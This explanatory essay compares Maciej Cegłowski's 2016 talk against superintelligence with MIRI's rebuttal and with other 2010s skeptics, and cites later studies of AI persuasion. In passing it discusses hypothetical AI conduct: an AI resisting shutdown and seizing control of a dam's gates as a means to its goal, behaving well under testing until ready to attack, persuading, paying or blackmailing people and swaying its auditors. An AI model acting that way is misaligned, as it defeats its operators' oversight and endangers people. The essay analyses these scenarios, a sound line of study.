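# Maciej Cegłowski's critique of superintelligence compared with other AI-risk skeptics of the 2010s

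## What did Cegłowski argue in 2016, and what was he arguing against?

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, gave the talk "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People" on 29 October 2016 at Web Camp Zagreb, a conference in Croatia. He argued that the fear of a self-improving AI wiping out humanity rests on unwarranted assumptions and is bad for the people who hold it. He posted the text on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). That December, the blog Boing Boing praised his "expert puncturing" of the case for alarm.

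Cegłowski was arguing against *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, a bestseller by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, published in 2014. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. He argues that building one would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. In late 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk called AI probably our biggest existential threat. Cegłowski said Bostrom's argument had persuaded both men, and he gave their support as a reason the scenario deserved a serious answer.

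Cegłowski and five other public figures were AI-risk skeptics in the 2010s, meaning that they publicly rejected or played down existential risk from AI, though most of them accepted that AI has other dangers. Andrew Ng co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep-learning project, and later became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, once ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, writes popular books on the mind and human progress. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, studies the social effects of AI and co-founded the AI Now Institute at New York University.

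### The case he attributed to Bostrom

Cegłowski laid out Bostrom's argument as six premises:

1. Thinking minds exist, so a thinking mind is possible.
2. The brain is an ordinary, if extremely complicated, arrangement of matter. With enough knowledge and technology, people could reproduce its workings in electronics.
3. The space of possible minds is large, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. Evolution never produced a motorcycle, but motorcycles outrun cheetahs.
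4. Computers can still get several orders of magnitude smaller and faster before they reach a physical limit.
5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics. It could redesign itself and carry on without relearning everything at a human pace.
6. Whatever goals an AI has, it will want to improve itself.

That last premise leads to recursive self-improvement. Once an AI is as good at designing AI as its makers, it can design the next version of itself without them. Each version is a better designer than the one before, and the cycle runs at electronic speed, so the AI could far surpass human ability before anyone reacts. It would then understand people well enough to talk them into giving it factories, custom DNA or an Internet connection. Cegłowski illustrates this with a robot built to tell jokes. It begins to help with its redesign, spends a weekend recompiling itself, and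 on Monday tells its makers a joke so funny that they die laughing. The rest of humanity soon dies too, even though the robot has no malice and its goal is to be funny.

The six premises don't specify the machine's goals, and a fast, highly intelligent machine that cared about people need not be a disaster. Bostrom therefore adds two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine won't necessarily have good goals. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Cegłowski partly addressed these ideas when he described the AIs in these scenarios as "evil by default". He also mentioned orthogonality by name and rejected it because he thought complex minds probably have complex motivations.

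In January 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that works on the problem Bostrom describes, answered the talk point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. MIRI's *February 2017 newsletter* (2017) credits the reply to Matthew Graves, then a new staff writer; a later copy of the page carries the name Matthew Gray (2017). MIRI complimented Cegłowski on setting out Bostrom's full argument but corrected the sixth premise. Bostrom holds that self-improvement, where feasible, is a useful subgoal for many goals, not that every intelligent machine will want to improve itself.

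The correction greatly weakens one of Cegłowski's better-known jokes. He said the smartest person he ever met was a roommate who lay around playing World of Warcraft, and asked why a superintelligence should be ambitious. One idle genius refutes the claim that all intelligent agents seek more power, but not the claim that most goals reward seeking it. MIRI agreed that people are not maximizers and thought engineers might be able to build AI with similarly limited aims, but argued that this would take deliberate work, because "maximization is easier to specify than laziness" and companies profit from systems that solve more problems faster.

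### Two ways of judging a strange idea

Cegłowski asked his listeners to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will land in two years. Someone who takes the inside view judges the claim by its arguments, and may be persuaded after an hour of talk. The outside view also considers how the claim resembles others and who believes it, in this case people who live in a remote compound and speak in unison. Cegłowski applied the two views to superintelligence in turn, first attacking the arguments for it and then describing what believing them does to people. He compared the belief to a religion and to string theory, and accused some believers of "AI cosplay". He closed with a version of the distraction claim, that attention to existential risk takes attention away from harms AI already causes, such as surveillance.

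MIRI counted eleven inside-view arguments and eleven outside-view arguments. It classed Cegłowski's comparison of today's science of mind with alchemy as an outside-view argument, but the comparison fits poorly there because it is about the state of the science rather than the character of the believers.

MIRI also named five propositions and wrote that dropping any one of them would bring it much closer to Cegłowski's position:

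- Power can grow without benevolence.
- Other things equal, more computational ability brings more power.
- It can also feed self-improvement, with doubling times closer to weeks than to years.
- There are strong economic incentives to build autonomous agents that maximize whatever objective their makers assign.
- A general problem-solver without empathy is easier to build than one with it.

Cegłowski's objections about capability mostly strike at the claims about power and self-improvement.

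Cegłowski began with the word "intelligence". General intelligence may mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, a grasp of human behavior, command of language or accurate prediction, depending on who is speaking. Without a definition, he argued, nobody knows whether it is a quantity that one can maximize. He suggested that the human level might be a trade-off, and that anything much smarter would sink into despair or contemplation. MIRI took this as a charge of equivocation, of sliding between two senses of a word in the middle of an argument, and replied that Bostrom does no such thing, but that was not quite Cegłowski's objection. MIRI's other reply is more relevant. It argued that the abilities that let people build submarines, particle accelerators and medicines evolved for other purposes, and that nobody has a separate brain module for marine engineering. Some problem-solving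 ability is therefore general, whatever one calls it. The trade-off is still possible, but Cegłowski offered no evidence for it.

### Hawking's cat and the persuasion experiments

Cegłowski said that Stephen Hawking could not get an unwilling cat into a carrier, however much he knew about cats. A new AI would be in the same position because it would be a program on a server, with no body, and would have to persuade people to do things. It might not understand them, since a mind far above ours may be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat. In a companion argument, the cat's owner is Einstein, whom Cegłowski described as "a burly, muscular fellow". Einstein would have to use brute force, and his intelligence would not help him.

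MIRI answered that a program with an Internet connection can do most of what it would need a body for. It can trade shares, send email, rent computing power and hire freelancers, who could put the cat in the carrier. The analogy is also weakened because people, unlike cats, act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so a program can persuade, pay or blackmail them through text alone.

Cegłowski's own talk gives MIRI some support here. He called himself "an incredibly persuadable person", recalled late-night radio shows that left him expecting a UFO to abduct him, and said that believers in superintelligence "can argue you into the ground." If clever people can do that to other clever people, the cat example is a poor guide to whether a superintelligence could persuade humans.

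Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues have since measured how well AI persuades people. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinions, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted ratings compared with the control group, and how much further AI shifted them.

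| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, four of them world champions | about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | about 16 hours of paid preparation in all | 9.7 | 4.1 |

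The debaters chose the issues and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Even so, no individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI's. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased donations by 21 pence per person over the control, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased them by just under 7 pence.

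With no limits on length or pace, the AI wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to the coached debaters' length and pace, roughly 50 words every minute and a half, its lead over them fell to zero. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to shift opinions more, whether or not the claims were accurate. The evidence therefore shows that the AI outpaces people, but not that it reads them better than other people do. This is a small-scale example of Cegłowski's fifth premise. It also undercuts his cat argument, because an AI's poor grasp of human psychology would not be the protection he supposed.

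Five to ten months later, AI's 12.9-point effect had shrunk to 1.9 points, although the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants had also agreed to the conversation, unlike the cat in Cegłowski's argument about Hawking. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without that agreement. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, it covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

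The weak result is consistent with experience outside the laboratory. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for AI persuasion in the 2026 American midterm elections and found little. One campaign that sent chatbot text messages reported replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. The Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise thinks getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive.

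A better version of Cegłowski's argument is that people, like the cat, can leave the room. That is reassuring about elections, but less so about Bostrom's scenario, where the machine needs to win over only a few people, likely engineers and operators who talk to it every day at work. Hackenburg and colleagues note that an AI with the wrong objectives might sway the people who audit it, but none of these experiments tested that. Moving someone 13 points on a policy question falls far short of getting them to hand over a password. But developers now routinely give their models an Internet connection without any persuading, and that is one of the things Cegłowski said the AI would need to talk people into.

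### Emus, islands and self-improvement

After the cat, Cegłowski used the example of emus. In the 1930s the Australian army hunted them with machine guns, but the birds scattered, avoided pitched battles and won. MIRI replied that repeated encounters favor the more adaptable side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats and now use traps, poison and birth control, and geneticists have worked out how to make a mosquito population breed itself out of existence. In an earlier reply to another critic, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, MIRI had made the more basic point that Bostrom never calls a superintelligence omnipotent. Humans are limited too, yet they have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees. The emus do show that a smarter side can lose a campaign it fights carelessly, and cities still have rats, so dominance is never complete. But an existential catastrophe does not require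 complete dominance. An advantage over humans like the one humans have over chimpanzees would be enough.

His objections to self-improvement are more technical and stronger. He argued that a surgeon cannot find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat until he is the best neurosurgeon in history, because everything in a brain connects to everything else. Artificial networks may be just as tangled. Yet a "hard takeoff", the jump from human level to far beyond it in a very short time, requires some feature of the AI that it can optimize repeatedly to get better at optimizing. MIRI said machines may differ from people in their ability to improve themselves this way. A program that finds a faster way to do its arithmetic can patch itself and restart, or copy its code and build a "child", and a better learning algorithm would help it in every new field.

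MIRI's examples concern the hardware, the arithmetic and the learning procedure, none of which requires anyone to understand a tangled, finished mind, as surgery would. An AI could produce a better successor the way human researchers do, by training one. Cegłowski's point therefore does not rule out self-improvement, but it is relevant to the pace, because training a successor takes time and computing power. A one-off gain from faster arithmetic is no evidence for MIRI's doubling times of weeks.

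Cegłowski's argument from childhood is also about pace. Even the cleverest human starts out helpless and needs years of contact with the world, and smarter animal species tend to have longer childhoods. He argued that an AI would have to learn from people and events that move at human speed, so its makers would spend decades raising it. MIRI pointed to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo was about two years old and Lee was 33, and MIRI guessed that they had played a similar number of games. That guess was far off, because AlphaGo trained on millions of games against itself. The true figure suggests that the program learned more slowly per game, but it also shows how little that matters when many games can be run in parallel with little effort.

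MIRI's medical example is better. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day for twenty years has about 100,000 consultations, roughly what Britain's National Health Service handles in 3.6 hours. A system trained on one year of its records would have the equivalent of fifty thousand years of practice. An AI does not need a childhood as long as a human's to learn from experience that others have already written down or that a computer can simulate. Cegłowski's objection still applies to knowledge that someone has to wait for, such as whether a new drug works after five years.

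On *Gilligan's Island*, an American sitcom about castaways, a brilliant professor can make a radio out of coconuts but cannot get anyone off the island. Cegłowski used the show to argue that intelligence belongs to whole civilizations. If Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, he argued, they would need centuries to make a microchip. MIRI thought he had this backwards, because software can copy itself onto every machine in a server farm, pass each new skill to all the copies at once, and start with humanity's accumulated knowledge. That would make it much more like a village of Einsteins than a lone professor. MIRI has the stronger argument about knowledge and teamwork, but Intel's designers would be stuck because they lacked factories, refined silicon and suppliers, and more copies of a designer would not produce those. A machine would depend on human industry until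 it could replace it, which is a reason to expect the machine to trade, hire and persuade at first.

### "We can't build anything right"

In an objection he called "Slavic pessimism", Cegłowski argued that people are too incompetent to make a superintelligent machine safe. He said they cannot even build a secure webcam. He also cited a 2016 case in which someone exploited a design flaw in a program on Ethereum, a platform that turns contracts into code, and drained tens of millions of dollars. He asked how anyone could write down ethics well enough to survive thousands of rounds of self-modification, when the people proposing this say there will be only one chance.

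The objection is fair as a criticism of a particular plan, and MIRI largely accepted it. MIRI chose to avoid plans that require solving ethics or getting everything right the first time, and to work instead on AI that has limited tasks, has little impact on its surroundings, and does not resist correction. But the objection also supports Bostrom's worry. If programmers cannot make complex systems secure, they will probably also fail to give a superintelligence the goals they intended, which is the failure Bostrom fears. Incompetence would be reassuring only if it also kept people from building powerful AI, and the webcam example doesn't show that it would, because an insecure webcam still takes good pictures.

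Cegłowski's opening story has the same difficulty. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos analyzed whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere by fusing its nitrogen, and they found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski explained that they could trust the result because they understood the laws involved fairly well. Toward the end of the talk, he said that our understanding of the mind is where alchemy was in the seventeenth century. If so, nobody can yet do the equivalent calculation for AI. That is a good reason to doubt confident, detailed accounts of the intelligence explosion, but it doesn't establish a margin of safety. MIRI doubted that our ignorance is so deep where it matters. It wrote that even if consciousness is a complete mystery, engineers might still build a machine that pursues its goals flexibly without understanding consciousness at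 all.

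## How did Ng, Brooks, Etzioni and Pinker argue that AI was no threat, and where did Cegłowski differ?

Ng, Brooks, Etzioni and Pinker relied much more than Cegłowski on the threat being far off, which makes their arguments easier to check against events. Cegłowski never said when a superintelligence might arrive. He granted on Idle Words that one is possible in principle, and that the smartest possible mind might be twice or sixty thousand times as smart as people.

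### Mars and the lizard

In February 2015 Ng told a reporter that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars." In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he explained that people might colonize Mars in hundreds of years and overcrowding might become a serious problem there, but nobody can do productive work on it today. He said he didn't know when evil AI might arrive, and that it might be hundreds or thousands of years away.

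When the reporter asked about the next 40 years, Ng replied that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He pointed to machine translation, where the best English-Chinese systems had been trained on nearly every parallel text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He may have been right that the methods of 2015 were not enough. But as Brooks (2026) points out in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared in June 2017.

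Ng's comparison also assumes that early work would be wasted. Two advocates of safety research had already disputed this in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). They expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but thought that making it safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination, as dealing with climate change does. If the preparation takes 30 years, work on a danger 40 years away has to start within ten. Ng had a stronger point when he doubted that anyone in 2015 knew which kind of program to prepare for.

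In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), Brooks wrote that with spectacular luck the next 30 years would bring AI "with the intentionality of a lizard". He argued that a malevolent AI would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools more dexterous than ours, and enough insight into people to outwit them, which would most likely take centuries. He suggested that the Roomba, made by his former company, was perhaps the robot with the most intention at the time. It circles a patch of floor while its sensors detect dirt, but it cannot tell a person from any other obstacle and has no concept of a house.

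Brooks also cited Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. The experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's, and forecasters tended to predict that it would arrive 15 to 25 years after they were writing. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing. But if the time scale is "a completely open question", as he wrote, he had no basis for his own estimate of "centuries" or for telling people to relax for that long.

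Brooks made a better argument a year later in *Mistaking Performance For Competence* (2015). He wrote that when people see a machine do one thing well, they assume it can do everything a person with that skill could do. A chess program can beat the world champion but cannot explain why one move is better than another. An image-labeling program can correctly label a picture of a baby with a stuffed toy, but it cannot guide a robot's reach to pick the baby up, and a collage of baby parts might fool it. Brooks blamed this mistake on "suitcase words", Marvin Minsky's name for words like "intelligence" that have many meanings.

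Cegłowski made nearly the same complaint about "general intelligence" as Brooks, but used it to question whether intelligence can be maximized at all. Brooks used it to argue that people were overestimating the machines of the next few decades. His argument is useful for forecasting but less reassuring about danger, because a machine could do harm without understanding what it was doing, just as a program beat Garry Kasparov without knowing it was playing chess.

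### Eighty replies to one question

Etzioni tried to settle the matter with a survey of AI researchers. In March 2016, the Association for the Advancement of AI sent 193 of its fellows, researchers with long records of significant work, a single question on his behalf. It asked them when "we will achieve" superintelligence, using Bostrom's definition. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), 80 fellows (41%) replied.

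| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

In the last two rows, 92.5% of the fellows (74) thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come. Etzioni reasoned that 25 years was beyond the foreseeable horizon, so few experts saw a threat. But in the first three rows, 75% (60) thought superintelligence would come. Neither percentage is the probability of superintelligence. A fellow who saw a 40% chance of it by 2041 would probably have chosen "more than 25 years", and so would one who expected it in 3000.

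Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised a more basic objection in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had never asked about danger, whereas Bostrom had. More than half of the researchers who replied to Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited in AI saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or catastrophic for humanity. This figure combines merely bad outcomes with existential catastrophe, so it is not an estimate of extinction risk. Russell had answered Etzioni's survey with "more than 25 years", and he objected that Etzioni took this to mean he wasn't worried. He and Dafoe wrote that by the same logic one could ignore climate change.

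Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016. He apologized for having quoted an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, said that data should decide such questions, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining disagreements. He did not address the point that his survey had left out the question of danger.

Etzioni also overstated what the survey covered. In Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he said he had asked when a computer would be "as smart as people are in the broad sense", and used the answers to put human-level AI at least 25 years away. He had actually asked about an intellect far beyond the best human brains, so the replies are little evidence of when AI might reach the human level. In the same interview he put existential risk decades or centuries away, but agreed that over a thousand years AI could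 "absolutely" spell doom for the human race. He and Bostrom therefore disagreed less about whether the danger was possible than about whether it deserved attention now.

### Does a smart machine want anything?

Pinker's argument would apply even if the machines came soon. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He described intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and said the goal comes from elsewhere. Some humans crave domination because natural selection shaped them that way, he argued, and people who expect the same of machines are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology". In *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 Popular Science extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he added that a designed system could just as easily be like the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that barbecue themselves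 for people to eat.

Pinker's premise is very close to the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom uses the thesis to argue that a brilliant machine need not have good goals, while Pinker uses his premise to argue that it need not have bad ones. Cegłowski rejected the thesis outright. He expected complex minds to have complex motives, and added on Idle Words that such motives may be part of what being intelligent means. He thought the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns everything into paper clips, would probably spend its time writing poems about them.

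Cegłowski and Pinker reach the same conclusion from opposed premises. Pinker treats a mind's goals as separate from its intelligence, while Cegłowski expects intelligence to shape them. If Pinker's premise is right, a brilliant machine could care only about paper clips, and Cegłowski has no reason to expect it to write poems. Pinker, in turn, cannot set goals aside if intelligence shapes them. A reader therefore cannot count the two arguments as independent reasons not to worry.

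Each argument also has its own gap. Complex motives don't make a mind harmless, since humans have them and still fight wars. Pinker's argument overlooks instrumental convergence, as one of his own examples shows. Suppose engineers tell an AI to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level. It can't do that if someone switches it off, the electricity fails or an operator opens the gates at the wrong time, so it would help to stay on, secure a backup supply and keep control of the gates. On Pinker's definition, a more intelligent system would be better at finding such means, so it could end up resisting its operators without any built-in wish to dominate.

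The World Economic Forum essay makes the related point that wiping out humanity would be a side effect of what the AI was doing. This also answers Ng and Brooks, who were looking for evil or malevolence. Still, instrumental convergence shows only that such steps are useful, and a system with a narrow task and few powers might never have the chance to take them.

In 2018 Pinker argued that scenarios in which an AI causes harm as a side effect of pursuing its goal are self-refuting, because they require an AI clever enough to rewire brains but foolish enough to misunderstand a simple instruction. He wrote in Popular Science that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence" rather than an add-on to it, and that the same is true of working out what a speaker means.

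In the same extract, Pinker repeats that goals are extraneous to intelligence. The two claims are consistent if he meant only that an intelligent system is good at balancing whatever goals it has. But then an AI whose goals don't include the lives of the people below the dam could balance its goals perfectly and still drown them. Intelligence would have to include concern for those people to rule that out, which would contradict his 2015 claim and bring him close to Cegłowski. He was right about the literal-minded genie, since current language models understand what "kill the light" means, but a system can understand what people want without caring about it, as a con man does with his victims.

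### Table saws and screwdrivers

Pinker also thought it "bizarre" to suppose that roboticists would not build in safeguards as they went along, since this would take only the common sense that went into food processors and table saws. He wrote that progress was slow enough to leave plenty of time for feedback, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage." Cegłowski, who thought people couldn't even make a secure webcam, had no such faith in engineers and was closer to Bostrom than to Pinker on this point.

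Pinker supported his argument with Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down"; they just call it building bridges. But in his reply to Etzioni, Russell had warned that deploying an optimizer more intelligent than its makers might be irreversible. The bridge remark makes more sense as a standard for AI engineers to meet than as evidence that they already meet it.

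Step-by-step testing works for table saws because they cut the same way in a test laboratory as in a workshop. Bostrom worried about a machine that might not behave so consistently. On Idle Words, Cegłowski describes one of Bostrom's scenarios, in which a program waits and secretly builds tiny replicators before it attacks. Feedback at every stage would not reveal the danger if the machine behaved well until it was ready.

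### More data, more chips

Cegłowski's "argument from actual AI" was that the field's successes came from "pouring absolutely massive amounts of data into relatively simple neural networks", rather than from programs that improved themselves. He said trained networks were opaque and could be improved only by retraining them on even more data. Pinker likewise credited faster chips and bigger data, and called each system an "idiot savant". Both described the technology of the time fairly well, but they took its need for data and computing power as a sign of its limits. Companies could and did buy more data and computing power. Pinker had written in 2015 that there would probably never be a sustained economic motivation to match the human mind, but by Brooks's account, training a new version of a leading language model now costs billions of dollars.

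Pinker thought the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI) barely coherent, and wrote in an extract published in Popular Science that he knew of "no projects to build an AGI". That claim was already out of date. DeepMind had described its mission as solving intelligence since its early years. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Pinker mentions in the same extract, counted 45 AGI projects in a survey published in November 2017. OpenAI said in its April 2018 charter that it would try to build AGI directly.

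In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, whose essay on being too easily persuaded Cegłowski had praised in his talk, compares Pinker's later forecasts with events. He recalls a 2022 debate about whether larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. By Alexander's account, Pinker guessed that they would not, but GPT-4 could do the addition. In 2023 Pinker wrote of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." An internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

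Etzioni's benchmark also became outdated. In 2016 he pointed out that more than 780 teams had competed for a $50,000 prize to build a program that could pass an eighth-grade science test, and none had scored above 60% on the multiple-choice questions. In 2019 Aristo, a program from his own institute, scored above 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in New York's eighth-grade exam.

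The systems are also no longer idiot savants. Alexander notes that the models best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without specific training in each skill. Brooks's warning about performance and competence still partly applies, because a fluent answer can be false. Brooks recalls that the first time he used ChatGPT, it gave him detailed instructions for calling software functions that did not exist. But he adds that specialized coding assistants no longer cause programmers the same trouble.

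### What the four men say now

Etzioni later named signs that would change his mind. A forum post, *new article from oren etzioni*, summarizes his 2020 list of "canaries", or warnings that general AI is close. They include fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, programs that formulate their own learning problems, and success on limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. He thought it would be too late for a warning by the time a machine passed the full test. The evidence on cars is mixed. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, driverless Waymo taxis blocked intersections while they waited for humans to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. But on conversation, Brooks wrote that the performance of ChatGPT and similar systems "pushes way past the old comparisons".

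Brooks has kept the most careful record. Every New Year's Day he scores the dated predictions he made in 2018, and in January 2026 he judged that they had held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. He had expected the next big thing in AI to emerge between 2023 and 2027 from work already published. Language models fit that description, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. He still expects no AI with a mouse's continuous existence before 2030, no robot as attentive as a dog before 2048, and none with a six-year-old's understanding of people before 2050. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, his mid-2026 update, lists seven of his AI and robotics predictions as still open.

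This record is good evidence about robots. No laboratory has yet shown one that can get around an ordinary cluttered house with steps. The record is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because most of the forecasts concern machines with bodies, and many are only predictions that something will not happen before a certain year. A program could do without dexterous hands by hiring people, as MIRI suggested.

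Brooks now puts more weight on how slowly technology spreads. He argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that software typically takes 20 years or more to reach wide use and that reshaping the world economy takes over 50. He also wants developers to keep language models "boxed in", though nobody has yet invented the mechanisms to do this for most uses. He worries about false and careless answers rather than a takeover, but he is less relaxed than Pinker, who puts his faith in common sense.

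Pinker has changed his position least. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined Alexander's September 2026 challenge to a public debate but stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", starting with the paperclip maximizer. He still objects to treating intelligence as a single scale running from animals through humans to an omniscient machine, and he argues that any system must learn about the world by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of the human level. The need to experiment may slow a machine down, but Bostrom's argument requires only a machine much more capable than people, not an omniscient one.

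In November, Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) discussed *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker noted that Alexander puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity between one in five and one in three. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) introduced a podcast with Pinker by asking where such "precise-sounding estimates" come from.

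At a US Senate forum in December 2023, Ng put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about one in 10 million over a century, Constantin (2026) reports in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. This is a much stronger claim than his Mars comparison, when he said he didn't know how far off the danger was. If there is even a 1% chance of superintelligence this century, his figure implies at most a one in 100,000 chance that it would kill everyone. In September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation. The latest wave of warnings had begun when an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Constantin writes that her outlet's reporting found the posts that followed were imitative rather than part of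 a coordinated campaign.

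## Did worry about superintelligence draw attention from harms already happening?

Crawford published *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem* in the New York Times in June 2016, four months before Cegłowski's talk. She was then a principal researcher at Microsoft and co-chair of a White House symposium on AI and society. Crawford (2016) wrote that warnings from Musk and Bostrom had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences", and called this hand-wringing a distraction from the discrimination in software that people were already using.

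In 2015, users found that Google's photo app labeled pictures of black people as gorillas. Nikon's camera software misread Asian people as blinking, and Hewlett-Packard's webcam software had trouble recognizing people with dark skin. Crawford blamed the training pictures, which engineers often choose. A system trained mostly on white faces will be worse at recognizing others.

Her most serious case came from ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom that had investigated widely used software for predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high-risk, and white defendants were twice as likely to be wrongly rated low-risk. Nobody outside the company that made the software could explain why, because its formulas were secret.

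In a passage that Boing Boing quoted, Crawford wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men", for whom the biggest threat was perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator". For people who already faced bias, she wrote, "the threats are here." Who was speaking may explain why conferences focused on superintelligence, but it doesn't make superintelligence any less likely, and a machine that killed everyone would also kill the people Crawford was worried about.

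That October, nine days before Cegłowski spoke, Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo took the argument to scientists in a *Nature* comment, *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016). They argued that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. The blind spot they identified was the lack of research on how those systems affect the people who live with them.

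Neither piece relies on superintelligence being impossible, or even far off, which sets Crawford apart from Ng, Brooks and Pinker. Her argument requires that present harms be serious and that worry about superintelligence draw attention away from them. Whether that shift in attention is a mistake depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 10% could accept all her examples and still want more money for work on superintelligence.

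### Microphones and lost jobs

Cegłowski agreed that the pressing problems were about how people could use AI to exploit one another or carelessly build immoral behavior into it. But he put surveillance first. On Idle Words, he argued that because AI worked by consuming data, anyone who thought this approach would lead to true AI would want to collect as much data as possible, in the rawest form possible. Google was then launching a home voice assistant, and he warned of "Orwellian microphones" in every house. He said that the industry had built a powerful system of social control and that the people running it were "distracted by a crazy idea".

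Cegłowski liked to cite a line from John Rich, that if everybody "contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains", many will die of cholera. He also said that worrying about superintelligence was as if the physicists behind the first atomic test had thought only about setting fire to the atmosphere and forgotten that they were making nuclear weapons. But those physicists had good reason to check the atmosphere, and they did so without forgetting the weapons, which shows that people can work on both problems.

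MIRI replied that the hunger for data "seems unrelated to AI alignment", the work of giving AI the goals its makers intend. It agreed that developers should get their data ethically, but asked how changing one's mind about superintelligence would affect that view. One answer is that people who expect data to bring about a godlike machine have a stronger motive to take it, though companies have plenty of motive without that belief. Ng, who thought worrying about evil AI was pointless, told an audience at Stanford's business school that some large companies launch products to gather data rather than revenue, and then make money from the data through a different product (Lynch, 2017).

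Ng himself worried about jobs. He said AI software would be "in direct competition with a lot of people for jobs", that Silicon Valley needed to admit this, and that hype about evil AI served to whitewash it. He wanted the government to pay unemployed people to study so they could return to work with new skills.

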